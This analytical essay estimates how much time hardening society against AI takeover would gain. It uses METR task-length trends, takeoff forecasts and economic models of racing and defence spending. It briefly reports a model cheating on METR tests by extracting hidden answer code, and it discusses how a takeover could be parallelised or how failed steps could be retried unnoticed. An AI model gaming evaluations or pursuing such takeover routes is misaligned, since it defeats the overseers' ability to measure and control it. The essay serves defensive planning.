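The number of doublings depends on the measure of capability, but the time gained does not. Forethought points out that a chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of their strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A program that improves from 1,500 to 3,000 has doubled its rating once, but over the same months its odds against a fixed opponent have doubled about 12 times on the usual scale.

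The time gained is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so both have to use the same measure. Multiplying three doublings of computing power by the doubling time for task length would give a meaningless number of months.

One could also measure the time gained with model release dates instead of doublings. If the first model that can defeat the old defences is released in January, and the first that can defeat the new ones is released in October, hardening has gained nine months on that task. This measurement is possible only in hindsight, but the gap between the two dates is what a forecast of the time gained predicts.

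Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite as soon as it stops making mistakes. Forethought notes that task length is somewhat similar, because a system could complete every kind of task in the test suite, at any length, and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

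The 20-month limit may be less alarming than it looks. If takeover requires an ability that the tests do not cover, AI could go through every doubling of task length and still be below the threshold for takeover.

### A threshold that keeps moving

So far the threshold has risen once and then stayed put. In practice defenders can keep improving, and wider deployment of AI can keep lowering it. If both capability and the threshold change at steady rates, then

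time until crossing = gap ÷ (growth of capability − growth of threshold)

The gap is the number of doublings in capability between today's best system and the threshold. If the gap is 6 doublings and capability grows by 3 doublings a year, AI crosses a fixed threshold in 2 years. If the threshold rises by 1 doubling a year, the gap closes by only 2 a year and crossing takes 3 years. If it rises by 2 a year, crossing takes 6 years. If it falls by 1 a year, crossing takes a year and a half.

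Doubling the threshold once a year gains one year, and doubling it twice a year gains three more. Each further improvement in defences gains more time because it removes a larger share of the remaining gap between AI's growth rate and the threshold's. If defenders could double the threshold three times a year, matching AI's growth, AI would never reach it.

A single raise has no such effect, because it increases the gap in the formula, whereas continuing improvement reduces the divisor. Defenders would have to raise the threshold by 12 doublings at the start to gain as much time as they would by raising it 2 doublings a year. A one-off raise also gains more time when the threshold is already rising. A raise of 3 doublings gains 1 year if the threshold is otherwise fixed, 18 months if it is also rising by 1 doubling a year, and 3 years if it is rising by 2.

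This favours continually improving measures over one-time ones. A company that replaces its firewall raises the threshold once, while one that uses each new AI model to search its software for flaws may keep raising it. Nobody has shown that any defensive programme can sustain even one doubling of the threshold a year.

Hardening has to arrive before AI crosses the old threshold, so a programme that delivers all its benefit at the end may be too late. Suppose the threshold is 3 doublings away, AI will reach it in 12 months, and a programme raises it by 3 doublings over 18 months. If all the benefit comes on the last day, AI will have crossed the old threshold six months earlier. If the benefit arrives evenly, the threshold stays ahead of AI throughout the programme, and AI crosses it in month 24.

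Accelerating growth removes most of the advantage of continuing improvement. The next table starts from the same gap of 6 doublings, and the first doubling takes 4 months in both cases. In the accelerating case, each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before.

| Change in threshold per year | Months until crossing, steady growth | Months until crossing, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
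| Falls by 1 doubling | 18 | 13.3 |
| None | 24 | 14.8 |
| Rises by 1 | 36 | 16.1 |
| Rises by 2 | 72 | 17.2 |
| Rises by 3 | Never | 18.1 |

A defensive effort that would hold AI off forever if AI capabilities grew steadily gains a little over three months if their growth accelerates. This is because the defenders improve at a constant rate while the AI's rate of improvement keeps rising.

Defenders might speed up too, if they use AI. If each doubling of AI capability also helps them raise the threshold by two-thirds of a doubling, the AI has to complete 18 doublings instead of 6 before it crosses. That takes 6 years under steady growth, but still only 19.6 months in the accelerating case. To delay the crossing beyond 20 months in the accelerating case, defenders would have to raise the threshold by at least a full doubling for each one the AI gains.

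### What the extra months are worth

Extra time reduces the danger only if people do something with it. The simplest way to value it is to treat a successful response, such as a reliable method of alignment or an enforced pause, as an event that arrives at random. If people are already working on it, and its chance of arriving is the same every month, then

chance that it arrives during the extra time = 1 − e^(−extra months ÷ average wait)

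where e is about 2.718. With an average wait of 12 months, 1 extra month gives a chance of about 8 per cent, 5 months about 34 per cent, and 12 months about 63 per cent. These are roughly the gains that three doublings produced in the earlier examples. Returns diminish slowly, so the first 5 months are worth about half as much as the whole year.

Those percentages apply only if the response hasn't arrived by the old crossing date. If people would have had 12 months anyway, they had a 63 per cent chance of responding in time. Another 5 months lowers the chance of being too late from 37 to 24 per cent, a fall of about 13 percentage points. If they would have had 24 months, the same 5 months lowers it by fewer than 5 points.

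This partly makes up for the smaller gains under accelerating growth. Compare the raise from 3 doublings to 6 in the two cases, assuming people start work today:

| | Months until crossing, before and after hardening | Chance of being too late, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 12 and 24 | 37% and 14% |
| Accelerating growth | 9.8 and 14.8 | 44% and 29% |

Hardening gains less than half as many months in the accelerating case, but it adds about two-thirds as much safety. Each month gained adds more safety because people had fewer months to begin with.

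The assumption of a constant chance is optimistic, and it fails badly if nobody starts responding. The average wait is then infinite and extra time doesn't help, as in the slow takeover stories.

The formula also fails for responses that need a fixed amount of time. If a government needs 10 months to build a system for shutting down data centres and starts 7 months before AI crosses the old threshold, a 3-month delay gives it enough time, but a 2-month delay doesn't help. The formula would give those two delays similar values.

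Most responses will probably come only after a warning, so the response window matters more than the total delay. If the warning comes at a fixed level of capability, hardening lengthens the window by the full time gained. But hardening may also postpone the warning. Better security could stop the smaller attacks that would have alarmed people, so the first visible incident would involve a more capable system.

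Suppose the warning would have come at 3 doublings and the threshold at 6, and hardening raises both by 3. Under steady growth, the window between them stays at 12 months. In the 0.8 example, it shrinks from 5 months to about 2.6 because the AI's capability is doubling faster by then. Both events come later, but people who wait for the warning have less time to act. Defenders can avoid this by reporting the attacks they block, so that a failed attempt still serves as a warning.

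AI might also speed up the response, for example by doing alignment research. If that research accelerates exactly as fast as AI capability, its progress depends on how many times capability doubles, not on how many months pass. Three extra doublings would then allow the same progress whether they took a year or a week. Forethought warns, however, that AI-driven research would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. Laws, elections and construction would presumably fall furthest behind.

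### The unknown inputs

Forecasters have some data on how long doublings take and debate whether they will get shorter, but they have almost nothing on how many doublings any real measure adds to the takeover threshold. The forum post *AI takeover failsafes and their counters* reports that a search found no structured account of which AI capability would defeat each safeguard and what each safeguard would cost, and it begins a table of its own.

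Without that number, we can only use the formulas in reverse, to calculate how much hardening a given delay would require. At a steady 4 months per doubling, a 6-month delay requires one and a half doublings. In the 0.8 example, the same delay requires about four doublings if the threshold is at 3 doublings. If the threshold is at 10, a 6-month delay is impossible because all later doublings together take only 2.1 months. It would be reasonable to ask anyone proposing to spend heavily on hardening which of these cases they are assuming.

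Some writers think even an enormous effort to harden the world would barely raise the capability an AI needs for takeover, because the easiest route would stay about as easy as before. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would find a way around any defences people could foresee. If people locked down the internet and the laboratories that make DNA to order, it might found a religion, or buy robots and build a secret laboratory.

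The objection is less convincing for weaker systems. If one of them could take over today's poorly defended world, closing the easy routes could still raise the capability needed for takeover by several doublings. The page's claim that hardening "wouldn't actually change the story in the long run" is also compatible with a delay.

The distance to the threshold is also unknown, and it matters much more if growth is accelerating. Under steady growth, raising the threshold by three doublings gains 12 months whether it is 3 or 10 doublings away. In the 0.8 example, the same raise gains 5 months if the threshold is 3 doublings away and 1 month if it is 10, so someone who thinks the two distances equally likely should expect to gain about 3 months.

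## Forecasts of how quickly AI would pass a raised threshold

Turning doublings into months requires an estimate of how fast AI capability is growing. The most widely used estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and measure capability by task length. The estimated doubling time ranges from about three months to more than six, depending on the years and tasks included. Forecasters disagree about whether growth is now accelerating. If it is, estimates based on past data would understate the current growth rate.

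### How METR measures task length

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with software tools, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person would need. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 per cent.

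The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

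*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. These figures are approximate because in March METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

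The choice of test tasks also affects the forecast. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. At that rate, hardening that raised the threshold by three doublings would gain nearly 11 months. At the rate measured on the new tasks, it would gain less than 9, though the difference comes mostly from the change in tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

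Forecasters who use these data assume a rate slightly slower than the fastest one. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead previously assumed a current doubling time of 5.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because new models were still following the fast trend.

METR compared several curves on the data up to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The shorter doubling times in recent years therefore don't prove that each doubling takes less time than the last. METR also saw no sign of the slowdown that would precede a ceiling. It warns that when only the early part of a curve with a ceiling is visible, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of that ceiling.

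Multiplying task length by the same factor may not raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

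Models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025, as the horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This may explain some of the rapid growth since 2024, but it can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 later reached more than five hours.

### Measurements above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

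The uncertainty was large even below that limit. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 12 hours. That interval spans two doublings, so the uncertainty about a single model is comparable to the amount by which substantial hardening would raise the threshold.

Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on which attempts METR identified as cheating and how METR scored them.

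In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

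### Signs that AI is speeding up its own development

A steady doubling time would predict future progress poorly if AI systems had begun to accelerate AI research. The most important evidence of such acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, including results from unreleased models, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

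METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic evidence, informal votes in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Speeding up one person's work does not speed up the company by the same amount.

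Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate relies on an index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

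The evidence from public models is less clear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule this out, but they come from one company, which was catching up with its competitors for part of this period.

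If task length keeps pace with Anthropic's index, a doubling of the pace would cut a doubling time of 89 days to about 44. Hardening that raised the threshold by three doublings would then gain a little over 4 months instead of 9. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the gain would be between about 3 and 7 months. This extrapolates from one company's progress to another kind of measurement, but it shows how much the estimated gain depends on a disagreement over redacted evidence.

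### Forecasts of the takeoff

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

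If these forecasts are right, AI could take a year or less to go from taking over research at one company to exceeding top experts at nearly everything. This would be close to a fast takeoff, so governments and companies would have to put most defences in place before it began.

Several simple methods gave roughly similar dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending Anthropic's recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the end of 2027 or earlier, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their full AI Futures Model, which lets AI progress feed back into research, and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Half of those reached the milestone by February 2027. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required a smaller speed-up in May, which seemed likely.

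Most of the methods draw on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The model had also failed an important test, since less than three months earlier the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was below 4 per cent in its most aggressive version. Lifland and colleagues treat this failure as a reason to expect faster progress, but it is also a reason to doubt the model. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

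In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more computing power.

Davidson, who had earlier estimated how large a software-driven intelligence explosion could be, divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI does more research work, more research work increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The first step now looks much stronger to him, and the third a little stronger. He sees the main obstacle in the second step, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Anthropic's acceleration shows that a shortage of computing power had not yet stopped progress from speeding up. Such a shortage could still do so later,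 and Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

He still expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never leads to an explosion. A doubling time of 4 months would then shrink to between 6 weeks and 2 months, so hardening that raised the threshold by three doublings would gain 4 to 6 months.

### What the laboratories' own tasks show

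In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts rest on the wrong data. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their AI systems succeed at real work inside the companies. According to Naam, the systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates of this task length based on benchmark scores were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

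Part of the gap was predictable, because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. The whole gap was 33 to 41 times, or a little over five doublings.

For hardening, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If growth is steady, a constant gap of five doublings would not change the time that hardening gains. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If the true doubling time were, say, a year, three doublings of hardening would gain three years.

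However, Naam's figures cover only five months at one company. As AI systems improve, staff presumably give them vaguer and more difficult tasks, which would hold down the success rate even among tasks of the same length. The figures are better evidence that tests overstate what AI can do at work than that AI progress has slowed.

He also disputes the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but spending covers more than computing power, and the redactions make the disagreement hard to settle.

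### Time gained at each rate

The table shows how much time hardening would gain if it raised the takeover threshold by three doublings of task length.

| Growth in task length | Doubling time | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019 | 196 days | 19 |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 131 days | 13 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 4 months | 12 |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 89 days | 9 |
| Twice the rate since 2024 | 44 days | 4 |
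| Accelerating, old threshold 3 doublings away | 4 months at first, then 20% shorter each time | 5 |
| Accelerating, old threshold 10 doublings away | 4 months at first, then 20% shorter each time | 1 |

The first four rows use past or estimated current rates and differ by only about a factor of two. The other three rows depend on assumptions about the future, which matter more.

Better measurements of current models could show whether the doubling time is now 3 months or 6, but not whether it will keep shrinking, which the bottom rows depend on.

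### Why task length may mislead about takeover

METR's tests measure skill at software and research. The tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and a computer can usually score the answers. A takeover would involve opponents who change their plans and people whom the AI has to persuade or deceive. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks are used.

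METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of tasks, including driving and using a computer's graphical interface. METR found similar exponential trends across domains but widely different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An AI could therefore have a horizon of weeks in programming but only minutes in another ability it needs for takeover.

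These points suggest that task length exaggerates the danger, but task length could also understate it. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could solve them at the same time. A takeover plan that can be split into short pieces might therefore require a much shorter time horizon than its total workload suggests. Thousands of copies of an AI could work on the pieces, each faster than a person, and the time horizon doesn't measure the speed or number of copies.

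The success rate creates a similar problem. An AI with an even chance of success at each step would very likely fail if a takeover has many steps and a single failure exposes it. If it can retry each step without anyone noticing, the same success rate may be enough. The task length required for takeover therefore depends partly on whether defenders detect failures.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what task length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers. Choosing a task length that corresponds to takeover would be far more speculative, since coding is the area the tests cover best.

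Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. If so, nobody can check in advance that three doublings in the table correspond to any particular improvement in defences.

### Months or years

If takeoff is very fast, hardening may make almost no difference. In 2014, Paul Christiano expected the world to prepare before AI became dangerous enough to take over. He now warns of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland worries that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months. A two-year programme to secure power grids would finish too late in either case.

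These warnings are outliers, however. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who fear an AI takeover expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half.

A warning that takeover could come within a year implies that the threshold is fairly close. On the accelerating curve in the table, 12 months covers about four doublings, and raising the threshold by three more would gain about 4 months. Hardening gains as little as one month only when the threshold is distant, and in that case even finished defences achieve little. When takeover is a year away, the difficulty is finishing the defences in time.

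If the danger is years away, defenders could test which measures work, replace the ones that fail and keep improving the rest as AI improves. At a steady 4 months per doubling, a threshold nine doublings away leaves three years to build defences, and raising it by three more doublings would add a fourth year. Governments would also have time to act on warnings from weaker systems.

Lifland and colleagues call for pausing, or at least slowing, AI development because they expect so little time. Slowing AI would also make hardening more valuable. Suppose the threshold is three doublings away and each doubling takes 4 months, so AI reaches it in a year. Raising the threshold by three doublings would make that two years, and so would halving the pace of AI. Doing both would make it four years, so hardening would add two years at the slower pace instead of one.

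Hardening can still matter to someone unsure how fast takeoff will be. If they give even odds to the table's 12-month gain under steady growth and its 1-month gain under accelerating growth, their expected gain is six and a half months, six of which come from the steady case. That is roughly half the gain they would expect if they were certain of steady growth. They could call hardening nearly irrelevant on these figures only if they were confident both that takeoff will be fast and that the threshold is still far away.

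## Published models of AI progress, danger and defence

Economists have begun to publish formal models in which both AI capability and the risk of catastrophe grow. These models derive the speed of progress from causes such as computing power and competition, so they can show effects that would be missed by assuming a doubling time. Hardly any include hardening. One has a rising threshold that could represent better-prepared institutions, but nobody in the model can choose to raise it faster. Another lets defenders spend money on security, but it concerns attacks on the financial system.

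### Gan's model of takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing AI companies move than they would under a common speed limit. Answering that requires a model of takeoff. Capability is an index that starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It rises according to

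speed of progress = research productivity × √(computing power spent on research)

Productivity depends on capability, because better models help to build the next ones. Gan assumes that productivity is ten times as high at the end of takeoff as at the start. In the model, total computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles only once a year. Companies that put half their computing power into research get through takeoff in 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

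The hazard, or chance of catastrophe per month, has two sources:

hazard = (danger of use + danger of training × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

The danger of use builds up every month that companies run a capable model. Each gain in capability adds to the danger of training, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. A pause removes only the danger of training. Safety knowledge from the companies' own research lowers both dangers. A year of that research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

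The model doesn't include hardening, because its safety knowledge is about AI systems and no term in the equation represents society's defences. Its "catastrophe" covers any catastrophic failure or loss of control, not just takeover.

Gan sets the chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff at 75 per cent, a figure also taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and tries 25 per cent as well. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability index, which lasts only about 3 of the 18 months, so the model provides no evidence that the danger would come so late.

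### Time gained in Gan's takeoff

Gan's model has no takeover threshold, but its growth equation gives the date at which AI reaches each level of capability. One can therefore use it to calculate how much time a higher threshold would gain. Gan does not make this calculation, and it is only an illustration. If takeoff lasts T months, the time AI needs to reach level F is

12 × log₂(1 + A × (1 − 10^(−F))), where A = (2^(T/12) − 1) ÷ 0.9

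The table applies this to the 18-month takeoff. The last column follows from Gan's assumption about when the hazard falls.

| Part of the capability index | Months AI takes to cross it | Share of total hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 11.0 | 9% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4.1 | 16% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.9 | 27% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.0 | 48% |

Hardening that raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 would gain 4.1 months. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 would gain 1.9 months, and raising it from 0.75 to 1 would gain 1.0 month. At 0.75, AI improves about four and a half times as fast as at 0.25, because research has become more productive and companies have more computing power. Much of this speedup depends on the assumed tenfold rise in research productivity. If productivity stayed constant and takeoff still took 18 months, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would gain 3.7 months.

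A longer takeoff gains more time, but less than one might expect. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch of progress range from 9 to 18 months, and Gan uses 36 months as a slow case.

| Length of takeoff | Gain from 0.25 to 0.5 | Gain from 0.5 to 0.75 | Gain from 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 18 months | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 36 months | 6.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

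Takeoff becomes four times as long between the first row and the last, but the gain from 0.5 to 0.75 becomes only 2.4 times as large, because computing power keeps doubling every six months however slowly capability rises. In the 9-month takeoff, AI reaches 0.5 in the eighth month, when research capacity is about 1.5 times its starting level. In the 36-month takeoff, AI reaches 0.5 near the end of the 32nd month, when research capacity is 6.3 times its starting level. The slow takeoff starts from much lower productivity, but the extra computing power has made up for a good part of that by the upper half of the index.

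If computing power stayed constant, the gain from 0.5 to 0.75 would rise in proportion to the length of takeoff, from 1.4 months to 2.8 and then 5.5. If computing power doubled every six months, the gain would not exceed about 3.2 months, even if takeoff lasted decades. So, in this model, slowing the growth of computing power would increase the gain from hardening more than slowing takeoff in some other way.

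A pause at the right moment would gain even more time. Suppose hardening has raised the takeover threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and companies stop capability research for a year when AI reaches 0.5. Research capacity doubles during the pause, so AI needs only one more month to reach 0.75 once research resumes. Hardening then gains 13 months, compared with 1.9 without the pause, because an unhardened society would already have been at risk of takeover when the pause began.

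In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan uses the same takeoff model to study a pause agreed by two rival countries. One country is six months behind and would initially need 12 months to catch up by secretly breaking the agreement. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months because its computing power has kept growing. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8.

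These figures in months can't be applied directly to the real world, because no one knows how many doublings of task length correspond to a quarter of Gan's index.

### Adding defences to the hazard

One can also add hardening to Gan's hazard equation, although Gan does not. If defences halved the hazard at every level of capability, the chance of catastrophe during takeoff would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. If they instead made catastrophe impossible until AI reached a capability of 0.5, and had no effect after that, the chance would fall only to 65 per cent, because three quarters of the hazard comes later. Defences that worked perfectly up to 0.75 would lower it to 48 per cent, about the same as Gan finds for the best slowdown of at most 12 months.

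Hardening that stops only the weaker systems therefore achieves little if the danger is concentrated at the end of the index. If the danger were spread evenly, complete protection up to 0.5 would lower the chance from 75 to 50 per cent.

Gan assumes that an AI still under control when the index reaches 1 could help align its successors, so the model stops counting the hazard at that point. A takeover threshold above 1 would therefore look completely safe in the model. If the assumption is wrong, such a threshold would only postpone the danger to a period the model leaves out.

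### A safety threshold that rises over time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a complete stop) to a maximum speed of 1. A "safety threshold" rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the best AI is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow the further the AI is above the threshold.

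Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the threshold could represent the state of alignment research or "institutional preparedness". Some kinds of hardening would fit that description. But their threshold differs from a takeover threshold, because crossing it only starts the risk of a disaster, and a company could remain above it for years without one.

Defences in this model can also catch up after AI has passed them. If the leading company pauses, the threshold keeps rising until it reaches the capability of the company's AI, and the risk disappears. The time this takes is the AI's lead over the threshold divided by the speed at which the threshold rises. Hardening could therefore be useful even if it comes late, provided developers pause and nothing goes wrong while they wait.

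Whether the companies would stop depends on profit. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Fudenberg and Koh find that a faster-rising threshold favours "pacing", in which the leader lets its AI improve only as fast as the threshold rises. With the profit figures from their worked examples and, for simplicity, an assumed constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, the companies cannot sustain pacing if the threshold rises at half the maximum speed of AI. If it rises at nine tenths of that speed, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. A company that keeps to the threshold gives up half its speed in the first case but only a tenth in the second.

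Lowering the hazard has the opposite effect. With the faster threshold, a hazard of 0.3 is enough to rule out permanent racing. But if hardening cut the hazard to 0.05, the companies could no longer sustain pacing, because the risk of disaster would be too small to outweigh the profit from getting ahead.

Gan finds a similar response. When safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, companies raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 per cent, but it would have fallen to 63 per cent if companies had kept to their old speed.

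In another illustration from Gan's equations, if hardening led companies to speed up by the same amount, AI would reach 0.75 in just under 16 months instead of 17. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would then gain about 0.8 months, less than half of the original 1.9. Real companies may not adjust their research budgets so precisely, but this effect may be a reason to combine hardening with a limit on speed. In Gan's model, a rule that binds every company could stretch takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

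Both models probably exaggerate how readily companies would race, because the companies in them care about a disaster only as far as it destroys their own business. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took everyone else's losses into account.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a different kind of threshold. Disaster strikes as if AI had crossed some unknown level of technology, and stopping development removes all further risk, even though companies can keep using what they have already built. As with the takeover threshold, nobody knows where this level is until something goes wrong. But the model doesn't include defences that could move the threshold, or a misaligned system that waits before attacking.

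### Defence spending against a growing attacker

Of these models, the one in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) deals most directly with defence. It includes an arms race between attackers and defenders who both use AI agents. The attackers want to harm banks or payment systems, and the model does not include takeover. Nagaraj and Lee both work for the US Federal Reserve System, but the monograph is preliminary and presents only their own views.

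Defenders can spend money on detection or on prevention. Detection limits harm that people can reverse, such as a temporary outage. To work, it has to keep up with the attacker's capability, so its cost grows as fast as that capability does. If capability grows at a constant rate g for ever, and defenders discount future costs at a rate r, then

total cost of detection = first period's cost ÷ (r − g)

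In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the first period's cost is 0.5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If the attacker doesn't improve, the total cost is 5. At 3.75 per cent growth it is 8, which is the defenders' entire budget, and at 9 per cent it is 50. As growth approaches the discount rate, the total cost rises without limit.

Prevention targets harm that nobody can undo, such as an irrevocable payment. Its strongest form deletes a dangerous possibility, for instance by removing an AI agent's authority to make such payments. In the example, deletion costs 2 however fast the attacker improves, because even a far more capable attacker cannot misuse an authority that no longer exists. Nagaraj and Lee caution that deletion and detection provide different kinds of protection, so deletion is not simply a lower-cost substitute for detection.

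Defenders can reduce many weaknesses but can't eliminate them. To hold the danger steady, they then need to add the same amount of prevention each time the attacker's capability doubles. That is much more manageable than detection, whose cost doubles each time. But prevention's advantage shrinks if better attackers also discover new weaknesses. Nagaraj and Lee show that the cost of prevention then rises without limit too, and the ratio between the two costs settles at a constant.

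The growth rates in the example are very low for AI. Task length that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, a rate far above any ordinary discount rate. If attackers' capability grew that fast, no budget could pay for detection forever. But defenders who want to gain time need to keep up only for a limited period, at a finite cost. The model leaves out the possibility that their costs will fall as they adopt better AI.

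Nagaraj and Lee also find that either side can win an arms race. Prevention makes it less worthwhile for attackers to improve, while capable attackers weaken prevention by finding new vulnerabilities. If defenders start with strong prevention against a weak attacker, the attacker's capability declines and the danger fades, but if they start with weak prevention against a strong attacker, prevention declines until none is left. The same yearly effort by defenders could lead to either outcome, depending on when they began.

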